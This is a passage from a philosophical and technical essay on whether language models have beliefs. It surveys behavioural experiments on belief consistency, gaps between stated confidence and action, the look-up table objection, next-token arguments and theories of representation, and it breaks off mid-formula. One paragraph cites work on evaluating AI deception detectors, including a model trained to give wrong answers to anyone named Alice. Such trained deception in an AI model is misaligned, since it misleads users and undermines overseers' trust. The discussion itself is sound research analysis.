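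The harder problem for an interpreter is that behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. We ask a question, for example, because we want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It may believe that Paris is the capital and want to inform us. Or it may have no view about France, believe that "Paris" is the likely next word in a text like this, and want to continue the text plausibly. Both hypotheses predict the same answer, so to tell them apart an interpreter needs situations where their predictions differ, or some way to determine what the model is trying to do.

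### One number for sixteen answers

Ward and colleagues made an early attempt to measure beliefs from behaviour alone. They asked models about sets of three claims, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". They counted a model as incoherent if it accepted the first two and rejected the third. Larger models did somewhat better, but there was no clear trend, and the most accurate and coherent model was Claude-instant-1.2, which was small even then. They also asked only for yes-or-no answers, so the method couldn't show whether a model would act on them.

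Smolin and Wilder's experiment is much closer to what the interpretationist definition demands. If a model believes to some degree that a patient is ill, that degree of belief should predict how it handles many different tasks concerning the same patient. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US national health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
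- **Werewolf.** In this game, hidden werewolves try to eliminate the other players. The model reads what one player has seen so far, in games that language models played against each other, and the unknown is whether a certain other player is a werewolf.
- **Forecasting.** The model reads the materials of a social-science survey experiment. The unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

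Each of nine models gave 16 answers per case. Three answers reported a probability, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One prompt asked only for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, while the other 12 also specified when to say yes, in three wordings. For example, the prompt could include an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%, a bet that gains 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, or a statement that missing an ill patient is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who wants only the best average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above 10%. Smolin and Wilder avoid much of the package problem by fixing the goal in this way.

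The degree of belief is a number z between 0 and 1, which nobody observes directly. For each yes-or-no prompt, Smolin and Wilder assume

logit Pr(a=1|z) = α + β·logit(z)

where a=1 means that the model says yes. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and the sigmoid function turns it back into p. The number α reflects how readily the model says yes to this prompt, and β, which must be positive, reflects how strongly the answer depends on z. For the prompt that asks for a number, the average answer is assumed to be z itself, so that z is on the scale of a probability.

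One patient in the paper's appendix is a 70-year-old man with no diabetes and no history of high blood pressure. If z is 0.2 for him (this and the other values here are invented), its logit is about −1.39. If the prompt with the 10% rule has α = 4.4 and β = 2, the right-hand side is 4.4 − 2.77 = 1.63, and the sigmoid of that is 0.84, so the model will probably recommend screening. The model might also be offered a bet that gains only 2 points, which is worth taking above a probability of 33.3%. With α = 1.4 and β = 2, the right-hand side is −1.37 and the chance of a yes is 0.20, so the same belief predicts a yes to screening and a no to the bet.

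An observer has to work backwards from the answers to z. Suppose z is either 0.05 or 0.2, and both were equally likely beforehand. Under the 10% rule, a model with z = 0.05 would recommend screening with probability 0.18, and a model with z = 0.2 would do so with probability 0.84. If the model recommends screening, the chance that z is 0.2 rises to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.18), or about 0.82. The observer then averages over both possibilities and predicts a 17% chance that the model accepts the bet. Smolin and Wilder do the same with a continuous z and more answers, after estimating α and β for each prompt from other cases.

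The equation is deliberately rigid, in that a higher z can only make a yes more likely. A single number can encode any 16 answers in its digits, so fitting the answers with one number means little unless a simple rule connects the number to the answers. When Smolin and Wilder tried a more flexible curve, or two hidden numbers instead of one, the predictions hardly improved.

They tested the predictions on cases they hadn't used for fitting. They inferred z from the three probability reports to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the reports. Their main measure, concordance, is how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the most capable models, the score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Scores were much lower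 for weaker models. Their chance of saying yes rose only weakly and noisily with z, while the strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z.

A spreadsheet could also do well on this test. If it computed a risk score from age and blood pressure and compared the score with whatever threshold the user typed in, one number would predict its outputs perfectly, and few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder's transfer tests are therefore more telling. For these they used a single α and β for all the wordings and compared z with the threshold τ that each prompt implies:

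logit Pr(a=1|z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this on two wordings and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. For the best models, concordance stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. So an observer who had only seen one of these models judge patients and survey experiments could predict how it would bet on werewolves. Predictions for weaker models got much worse.

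The best models are also good at reporting the number. The probability a model stated was enough to give an observer over 90% of the predictive performance that all its other answers together provided. With weaker models, the stated probability was a worse guide, and the wording of the decision mattered more. They often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was a bet. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder plotted. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that the weaker models lack beliefs, since those models' answers to each wording still varied with a common z. On their reading, a weak model may have a degree of belief without holding it as a probability that it can compare with a stated rule.

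The experiment tests only one-off decisions, each about a single claim, so it doesn't check whether a model's belief about one player fits its beliefs about the others. The prompts also included an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down a probability, compare it with the threshold and answer accordingly. Its behaviour would still be predictable, which is all an interpretationist requires, but this wouldn't show whether the model acts on beliefs it hasn't just put into words.

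Smolin and Wilder also asked how much of a belief forms during that reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking for a number. For each case they sampled five stretches of reasoning, and from the end of each stretch they sampled five separate answers about how probable the unknown was. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from the reasoning that preceded them. That share would be small if the model's view of the case were fixed in advance.

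In a second version, all 16 questions followed each of 20 stretches of reasoning per case. Answers that followed the same stretch usually predicted each other better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different stretches about the same case. But even answers from different stretches predicted each other better than chance. It seems that instances of one model start with similar leanings and that some then reach different views through their reasoning.

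### When stated confidence and action come apart

Other researchers have found models that say one thing and do another. In *Large Language Model Confidences Don't Align With Their Actions*, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would bet on events in the direction of their stated confidence, and found a mismatch. If a model says that an event is likely and then bets against it, an interpreter has three options, all bad: the model doesn't believe what it says, it doesn't act on what it believes, or describing it in terms of beliefs isn't useful.

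A cautious person can think that rain is unlikely and still carry an umbrella, so an action that seems to conflict with a stated belief may only reflect a preference. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for tests that hold whatever the model's preferences are. The first is that a stated probability should include everything the model knows that is relevant to the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of having a disease, but recommends treatment for only 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 turn out to have the disease, but only 5 of the others do, then the model's decisions contained information that its stated 20% left out. No near-rational agent who held the stated belief would have acted as the model did.

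A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added a second. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has the disease. They applied both tests to several families of models on diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. The stated probabilities left out some of the models' information about the diagnosis, since the models' decisions predicted it better than those probabilities alone could. The difference was small for the strongest models.

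Some of this difference may come from the method. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that the first answer couldn't influence the second. But in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, separate runs on the same case often produced different probabilities. If each run's probability is slightly wrong and its decision is consistent with that probability, the decision from one run will still add information to the probability stated in another, much as a second doctor's opinion adds to the first. The test would then show a gap even though the decision and probability were consistent within each run.

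Differences in capability probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Yamin and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as models become more capable. Smolin and Wilder, using a related measure, found under 5% leftover information in highly capable models, though Wilder worked on both papers. Pal and colleagues published in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed. But stronger models also follow instructions better, and a model that fails to follow the rule in the prompt can look as if it isn't acting on its beliefs. Settling the question would require giving Pal and colleagues' bets to both older and newer models.

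One result doesn't fit a simple explanation based on capability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four models without a reasoning phase. The models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later had to choose between giving the user the answer and abstaining. Stated confidence predicted this choice well, but was considerably worse at predicting whether the answer was correct. An internal state already contained information about the choice before the model was told it could abstain, and this information lay along a direction roughly at right angles to the one for correctness.

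A dispositionalist may accept that, since readiness to act on an answer is a large part of believing it. An interpretationist should be more worried, because a rational agent's confidence should follow the evidence, and here something closer to resolve than to such confidence seems to guide what the models say and do.

### Role-play and small changes of context

A model asked to play a medieval astronomer will say that the sun goes round the earth, but it is unclear whether it has acquired a new belief. When an actor says the same on stage, we know that he doesn't mean it, because the line is a tiny part of what he says and does. A model in a conversation has no life outside it for us to compare. If we have only its behaviour to go on, that behaviour fits the astronomer's beliefs.

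Interpretationists can reply that we can usually get more behaviour to interpret. For example, we can interrupt a model that is speaking as a medieval astronomer and ask it for code to point a real telescope. If the code puts the sun at the centre, the best explanation of the whole conversation is that the model is playing a part. If the code follows the medieval theory even after we explain that an expensive instrument depends on it, it starts to seem reasonable to say that this instance believes the theory.

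Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend similar experiments, in which researchers vary the scenario and see how the model's actions change. They compare models to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more plausible. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a similar association, and need not have any belief about what Alice will think.

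Smith and colleagues are much less confident than Dennett that the experiments will settle the question. They found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes. A statement may therefore look like a lie because the model said the opposite elsewhere, yet be honest in its context. They think that, in the worst case, there may be no definite fact about what a current model believes.

Ordinary changes in context can also affect the confidence a model expresses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the confidence models expressed in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between about 135% and 243% when the user supplied the same options, depending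 on how the researchers measured confidence.

An interpreter can explain away part of this. Overstated confidence may still track a sensible degree of belief, just as a thermometer that reads too high still tracks temperature, and people are also attached to their own answers. But the interpreter has to correct the confidence differently depending on who gave the answer, and each such correction makes the hypothesis that the model is a rational believer less useful for prediction.

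Interpretationists can also adopt Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation has its own believer. Ward and colleagues distinguished traits that stay steady through an interaction from traits that mirror what the model has already said, and found that truthfulness can be either, depending on the context. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to a single thread of conversation. But if each conversation has its own beliefs, a short one contains so little behaviour that many different sets of beliefs and desires will explain it equally well. The interpreter then has to rely on what the model would have done had the conversation gone differently, which researchers can find out by running it again.

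### The look-up table

Representationalists have an older objection, which doesn't depend on how language models behave. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation it could have, up to a certain length. Whatever you type, it finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored there. It could talk about Paris exactly as a well-informed person does. Yet it never works anything out, and the only connection between its replies about the Louvre and about trains to Paris is that the programmers wrote both. Most people who hear the example feel that the machine has no beliefs. If they are right, behaviour can't be what makes something a believer.

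One reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every text of 100 tokens would need about 10^470 rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Anything that talks sensibly at length must therefore produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. This is a good reason to treat rich behaviour as evidence of more than look-up, in people and in language models, although how much current models rely on memorised text is a further question. The reply is weaker as a defence of interpretationism, because interpretationism is a theory of what belief is, and an imaginary machine can count against such a theory even if nobody could build it.

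An interpretationist can also accept that the table has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that very simple creatures can have beliefs on this view, and someone who already accepts that may be willing to say the same of the table. Others take this conclusion as a sign that the view ascribes beliefs too freely. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Both sides can use Chalmers's term "quasi-belief". As Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines quasi-belief just as interpretationists define belief, but only as a stipulation, not as a theory of what belief is. Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs about Paris, and a language model may have them too, but that doesn't settle whether either has beliefs.

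The last option is to amend the theory so that a believer must both behave like one and produce that behaviour in the right way, for instance by drawing on the same information for many different replies. This rules out the table, but it also means that we can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether something has beliefs, and must look at the activations too. The amended theory still requires less than Fodor did. A model's replies about the Louvre and about trains need only share some of their causes, and those causes could be spread across the whole network without any single state that means that Paris is in France.

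## The case that language models have no beliefs

The way Block's machine produces its replies makes it seem to have no beliefs. Sceptics about language models often argue similarly. They accept that a model's answers can be as good as a person's, but hold that how it produces them, or what it was trained to do, rules out belief.

### Only predicting the next token

The best-known argument comes from Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan distinguishes a chatbot from the "bare-bones" model inside it, which takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. If we give this model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, we have really asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, rather than who first walked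 on the Moon.

A good completion of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "Neil Armstrong". For "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it is "the Shire", and for "Twinkle twinkle", it is "little star". To us these are very different, because the first answer is true, the second is true only in a novel, and the third is just how the rhyme goes. The model does the same thing in all three cases, which is to predict the words likely to come next.

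Shanahan allows that a model may know which words tend to follow which, but he thinks it would be a category mistake to confuse this with knowledge of the world. For example, a model may know that "Burundi" is the likely next word after "Rwanda's southern neighbour is", but he doesn't think this amounts to knowing where Burundi lies. If it did, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would also be knowledge of a fact about the world, but "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that because every stage of training teaches models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have must be about statistical correlations between tokens.

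Shanahan also considers whether a model might develop something like beliefs because they help it predict. He answers that a bare model only models which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't be sensitive to whether those words are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), the philosophers who later proposed the four standards for belief-like states, reject this last step in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They point out that an investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about the firms she invests in, because she needs them to make a profit. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, but it doesn't follow that humans can't track the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing.

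Tracking the truth could help a model predict text. For example, a model might be given the prompt "The train leaves Paris at 9:40 and takes two hours and five minutes, so it arrives at". Perhaps nobody has ever written this sentence, but most people who write such sentences get the time right. A model that calculates the arrival time will therefore predict better than one that relies only on which times are common in sentences about trains.

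Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that language models have beliefs. They cite evolutionary models in which creatures do better by misjudging what is at stake, and others in which learning about the environment before acting has no benefit. A text predictor has to predict mistakes, lies and fiction as well as true statements. Whether this leads it to track the truth is an empirical question, which we can't answer just by knowing that it predicts tokens.

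The word "just" in "just a next-token predictor" has its own problems. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that someone even more reductive could say a model just crunches numbers. We can reasonably call it a next-token predictor instead because of its objective and the way training rewards and punishes it. They argue that similar reasoning supports descriptions at a slightly higher level.

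Shanahan now rejects the simplest reading of his argument. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that by saying models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. In his view, the word applies most naturally where people find things out and adjust what they say and do. If you ask someone whether a pot is full of water, they can go and look. A simple chatbot can't, but Shanahan thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers add image input, web access, the ability to run code, and finally a body.

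In his earlier paper, Shanahan had already required, much as Helton does, that a believer be able to update its beliefs on evidence from the world. In the 2024 version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject that requirement, and add that models would meet it anyway, through training and through temporary updates within a conversation. Today's coding agents come closer to Shanahan's example than the chatbots he was writing about. An agent that suspects a bug in one file, runs a test and then looks for the bug in another is doing much the same thing as looking at the pot in that example. So Shanahan's considered position gives much less reason to deny such agents beliefs than his famous remarks about sequence prediction suggest.

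### Looking answers up

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that predicting tokens may involve tracking the truth. A sceptic can answer that models predict tokens from memory instead. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together bits of language from its training data. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that this could mean two things. If it means only that models combine words according to statistics, it describes their task but not how they do it. If it means that they draw their output from a vast learned table of text patterns, it describes their method, and a model that worked this way would not need an internal state about France.

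Models certainly memorise. Yetman cites evidence that neural networks can store very large sets of random data, and that larger language models memorise more of their training text. Failures on unfamiliar problems are also consistent with memorisation. Goldstein and Levinstein mention reports that GPT-4o, by now an old model, couldn't solve simple variants of a logic puzzle known as "Cheryl's Birthday".

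But a table can only give back what is in it. For example, a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for models that succeed on problems their training can't have covered, and describes two such models.

One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves. At its best, it predicted legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check whether it had memorised sequences of moves, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. They then tested it on ordinary games, many of which included positions it could not have seen in training. Its predicted moves were still legal 99.98% of the time.

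In the other case, Patel and Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could name blues after seeing examples of reddish colours, each given as a numerical code with its name. After 60 examples, the right name was among GPT-3's top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. GPT-3 could have memorised the real codes from web pages, so they also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a wrong name but kept neighbouring colours together. A model that relied on memorised pairs should have done much worse, but GPT-3 scored 36%. It must have used information about how the colours are related.

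The Othello result is stronger, partly because researchers also found a representation of the board in the model's activations and changed the model's moves by editing it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the model may choose its moves with thousands of one-off rules instead of a few general ones, which a sceptic might call a kind of look-up. But these rules go from board positions to moves, and the model's input is only a list of earlier moves, so it has to work out the position before it can apply them.

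Some critics suggest that language models work by approximate retrieval. Yetman illustrates this with a translation program that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program gives the same French translation, "chaton". Yetman argues that such a program does use representations, because it compares each new word with stored features. He responds similarly to the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, arguing that compressing text is a way of forming representations.

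He seems right about both, but this establishes little about belief. The translation program represents spelling and nothing about cats. Compression could lead a model to represent more than that, since a method for adding takes less space to store than a million sums. How much more will differ between models and between subjects.

Yetman also warns against treating success on new problems as proof of representation. In his example, Maha is driving home by her usual route when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. Or she may have tried every road, or turned right at every corner out of habit, and happened to pass the school. The result is the same in each case, so we would need to know what went on in the car to tell how she did it. With a language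 model, that means examining the activations.

People can believe what they have memorised. Most learned the capital of France by rote, and they still believe it. Block's machine seems to lack beliefs because it stores replies, each useless in any other conversation. A model that stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and used it to answer questions about embassies, trains and the Louvre, would also be looking something up, but in much the same way as people do.

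### When everything counts as a representation

In 2017, the philosopher William Ramsey complained that neural network researchers use the word "representation" for essentially anything that causally mediates between input and output. He thought the representational theory of mind was turning into the theory that the mind is whatever is causally relevant to processing, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook" (quoted in Yetman).

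If Ramsey is right about this usage, many claims about language models are much weaker than they sound. Every activation in a transformer lies between the prompt and the prediction. If that is enough to make an activation a representation, then saying that a model represents the capital of France means only that something happens between the question and the answer, just as something happens in a doorbell between the press and the ring. A theory on which beliefs are representations with a certain role could not then use such claims to show that models have beliefs.

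Representationalists can accept the complaint and use a stricter definition. Yetman proposes one with four conditions on what information a state carries and how the system uses it. His examples, and some from earlier experiments, help show what any such definition must exclude.

A definition of representation has to exclude states that affect the output without standing for anything. Before most steps, a transformer rescales each vector by a number computed from the vector's own entries. This number affects every answer the model gives, including its answers about France, but we have no reason to say the number is about France. The definition also has to exclude information that a system carries and never uses. A map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the printer's stock for a driver who only uses the map to find her way.

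A system's use of a representation also has to depend on what it represents. If you mop up spilled milk with a map, it doesn't matter which city the map shows. Similarly, almost any large enough edit to an activation will change a model's output. But in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment on capitals, the edit for Japan produced "Tokyo", which suggests that the activation had its effect because of what it stood for.

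The hardest states to exclude are those that represent something close to what the researcher was looking for. Yetman describes work in which BERT, an early language model, had to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It did well on common tests, partly by answering yes if all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first. By that rule, "the man bit the dog" follows from "the dog bit the man". A probe might find a state that separates the pairs for which BERT answers yes from the rest, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents logical consequence when it only represents shared words.

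This example also makes Yetman doubt that there is a sharp boundary between representations and other internal states. The shortcut works in some settings and fails in others, so whether it explains BERT's success depends on which settings we want to explain. But even a vague boundary excludes many internal states. The rescaling number clearly isn't a representation in the stricter sense, while Othello-GPT's encoding of the squares clearly is. Ramsey's objection is therefore a reason to distrust the word "representation" in a paper's abstract, but it doesn't give us any reason to think that language models lack representations in the stricter sense.

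### Truth as the standard for belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states could be beliefs.

The argument starts from an old idea in philosophy, that belief aims at truth, meaning that a belief is correct only if it is true. If you wrongly believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is incorrect even if the extra confidence improves your cooking. A state that isn't held to this standard, such as imagining or supposing, is not a belief.

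A base model, which has been pretrained on text and had no further training, is supposed to match the probabilities in its training data. Its internal states are supposed to help with that, and they are defective only if they don't. Hofweber and colleagues apply this standard even to a model that contains a detailed picture of the world. If a simplified, false picture predicted the text best, its falsehood wouldn't make it defective. Even a true picture would be correct only because it helped with prediction. So, on this argument, a base model has no beliefs.

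An example with invented numbers shows how the two standards come apart. Suppose that 60% of the texts that answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" say Canberra and 40% say Sydney. Pretraining penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A base model that gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 has an average penalty of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

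Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the training texts that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 40% say Sydney. The model's loss on each text is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the city named there, and pretraining lowers the average loss. A model that gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 has an average loss of about 0.67, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.85. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, which repeats the mistake as often as people do. If developers then train further with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first model's average reward is 0.6 and the second's is 0.99. This training favours the second model because Canberra is the capital.

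Hofweber and colleagues think that later training of this kind can change the standard that applies to a model's states. They discuss three ways in which a model might come to have beliefs:

- **Fine-tuning.** People rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts its weights to earn better ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, among other things, the model's states can acquire the goal of being true.
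- **Perception.** A camera feeds images to the model, and its states respond to what the images show, much as our beliefs respond to what we see.
- **Curated text.** Developers train the model only on text they have chosen because it is true. It isn't enough for the text to happen to be true, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

They doubt some of this themselves. Raters reward what they think is true, so if most of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the model would learn to say so. Shanahan is more sceptical about fine-tuning. He thinks a fine-tuned model still models how human text continues, only slightly skewed towards what raters like. Developers can avoid relying on raters' opinions where software can check the answers, as with arithmetic and much computer code. It is less clear whether such checking would make truth the standard for what a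 model represents about Australia. It might if the model handled truth the same way on every subject, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard requires.

The condition on curated text oddly implies that two models with identical weights can differ in whether their training gives them truth as a standard. This would happen if both learned from the same text, but one model's developers chose it because it was true and the other's because it was cheap. The two models would still have the same activations and give the same answers to every prompt. Philosophers who think that functions come from history can accept this, but those who think that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in the system now will find it hard to accept.

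A more basic difficulty is that a part can have a different standard from the goal that shaped the whole. Evolution favoured hearts because they helped animals to reproduce, but a heart that can't pump blood is defective even if the animal has offspring. Similarly, suppose pretraining shaped a state in a base model because it kept track of which cities are capitals, and this improved predictions. It is natural to say that the state is for keeping track of capitals, and that something is wrong with it when it represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, even if the error helps the model predict a particular text.

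Hofweber and colleagues also seem to need the claim that a state can owe its standard to the way it usually helps. Raters reward text, not activations, so truth can become the standard for a model's internal states only because true states help to produce true text. False states sometimes do too. A model that represents Canberra as Australia's largest city, and the largest city as the capital, will correctly answer that Canberra is the capital. If those two states are defective despite the correct answer, then a state can owe its standard to the way it usually helps, and pretraining could make truth the standard in the same way. If they aren't defective, fine-tuning doesn't produce beliefs either.

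The argument still distinguishes states that track what people say from states that track what is true. Many of a base model's states may be of the first kind, because it has to predict what confused and dishonest people write. Training it to answer correctly rewards it for relying on the second kind when the two conflict. Hofweber and colleagues similarly see no reason why a base model ought to be consistent, because it learns from text full of contradictions, while people learn from a world without them. They think a model fine-tuned for truth ought to be consistent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

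### What the arguments would rule out

The claim that a token predictor's mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth has the least support of these arguments, but it is the only one that would rule out belief in every language model, regardless of its training or what researchers find in its activations. The argument that beliefs must have truth as their standard would rule out belief in all base models, if a state can't acquire that standard by being useful for prediction. But people mostly use chatbots and agents, which are trained further, and for these the argument depends on what the later training rewarded.

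The look-up argument has to be settled separately for each answer, because the same model may retrieve the end of a nursery rhyme but calculate when a train arrives. Ramsey's objection rules out much of the evidence offered for representations in language models, but it doesn't show that any model lacks them. An objection to all models that learn only from text would need another basis, such as the claim that their states can only be about text.

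## Whether activations represent the world or only text

Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France has a belief about a city. A model that learns only from text has encountered the word "Paris" and the words people write near it, but not the city itself. Many current models also process images, but most of the debate concerns text. If a text-only model's activations can only be about words, the closest it can come to that person's belief is to represent that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is". Whether its activations can also be about the city depends on what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have given at least four answers.

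### Four theories and one activation

Suppose an activation in a model has a high value along a certain direction when the text so far is about Paris, and a low value otherwise. The four theories disagree about what, if anything, this "Paris activation" represents.

Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually occur together. In 1981, Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this idea. On his strict definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein give it, a state carries the information that p if and only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. Suppose 1% of all texts are about Paris, but 95% of the texts that produce a high value of some activation are. A high value then raises the probability that the text is about Paris from 0.01 to 0.95. But it also raises the probability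 that the text mentions France and that the word "Seine" will appear soon, so the information alone doesn't settle which of these the activation represents. The activation may also carry little information about the city itself. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so a word is an unreliable sign of the thing.

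**Causal connection.** On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it, which makes mistakes impossible. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog, but sometimes a bee does. On this theory, the state represents "flies or bees", so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no error. Similarly, the Paris activation might have a high value for a story about Paris, the Trojan prince. We would like to call this an error, but the theory makes it a correct response to "the city or the prince".

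The activation also has a chain of causes, in which the city leads people to write about it, they produce the word "Paris", and the word produces the activation. The word is the nearest cause, which seems to favour the view that the activation represents the word. But no single word is needed, since "the French capital" or the Chinese name for Paris might produce the same high value. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same core features become active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. The different expressions for Paris have almost nothing in common as strings of characters, but people use them all for the same city, so a causal theorist can argue that the activation represents the city.

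A map of France represents Paris and Lyon partly because the distances between its dots match the distances between the cities. Rats seem to have something similar. Each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus is most active in one location, and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. On structural correspondence theories, a language model's activation for Paris represents nothing by itself, but only through its relations to the activations for places such as Lyon, London and Tokyo. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 language models and recovered the approximate coordinates of places and dates of events.

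Corresponding to the world isn't enough for activations to represent it, because almost anything corresponds to something. Williams imagines that the distances between points in the space of a frog's neural activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because the match does nothing to explain how the frog catches flies. To represent something, a system has to exploit the correspondence, which means that its success depends on how good the match is. A language model could exploit a correspondence with text rather than with the world. Writers probably mention Paris more often with Versailles than with Vladivostok, so a record of which names occur together would look somewhat like a map. The model might rely on a match between its activations and the text, and the activations might match the world only because the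 text does.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory explains a state's content by what the state was selected to do. *Teleosemantics* illustrates her idea with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The second call is true when there is an eagle, because that is when looking up helps the monkeys survive. The call's content depends on the response of its "consumer", the monkey that hears it. In a model, the later layers are the consumers of the Paris activation, and its content depends on which of their ways of using it were rewarded during training.

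Nicholas Shea (2018) combines these ideas. On his theory, a state can represent something by correlating with it or by belonging to a set of states that mirrors it, but only if the system exploits this relation to perform its tasks. Those tasks are outcomes stabilised by a process such as evolution, the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. The theory allows for error, because if the Paris activation has the function of responding to the city, then a high value for the Trojan prince is a malfunction. But we can't yet conclude from the theory that the activation represents the city rather than the word, because we still have to find out which relation the model exploits and which outcomes its training stabilised.

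### The board behind the moves

The best-known evidence that a network can represent the situation its text describes is Othello-GPT, a small network from 2023. It was trained on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", from millions of games in which software chose legal moves at random. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour many times, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

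Li and colleagues' most accurate probes were small neural networks. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were much less accurate. This added to the worry that the probes, rather than the model, had computed the state of the board.

Li and colleagues largely answered this worry by editing the board state that the probe read from the activations. To change a square, they adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe classified the square differently, and did the same in the layers above. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board even when no legal game could reach it. The network can't have memorised which moves follow such a position.

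Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well after all if the labels are "mine" and "yours", meaning that a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black whenever m and t are equal. A linear probe that sees only m and t computes

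w₁m + w₂t + b

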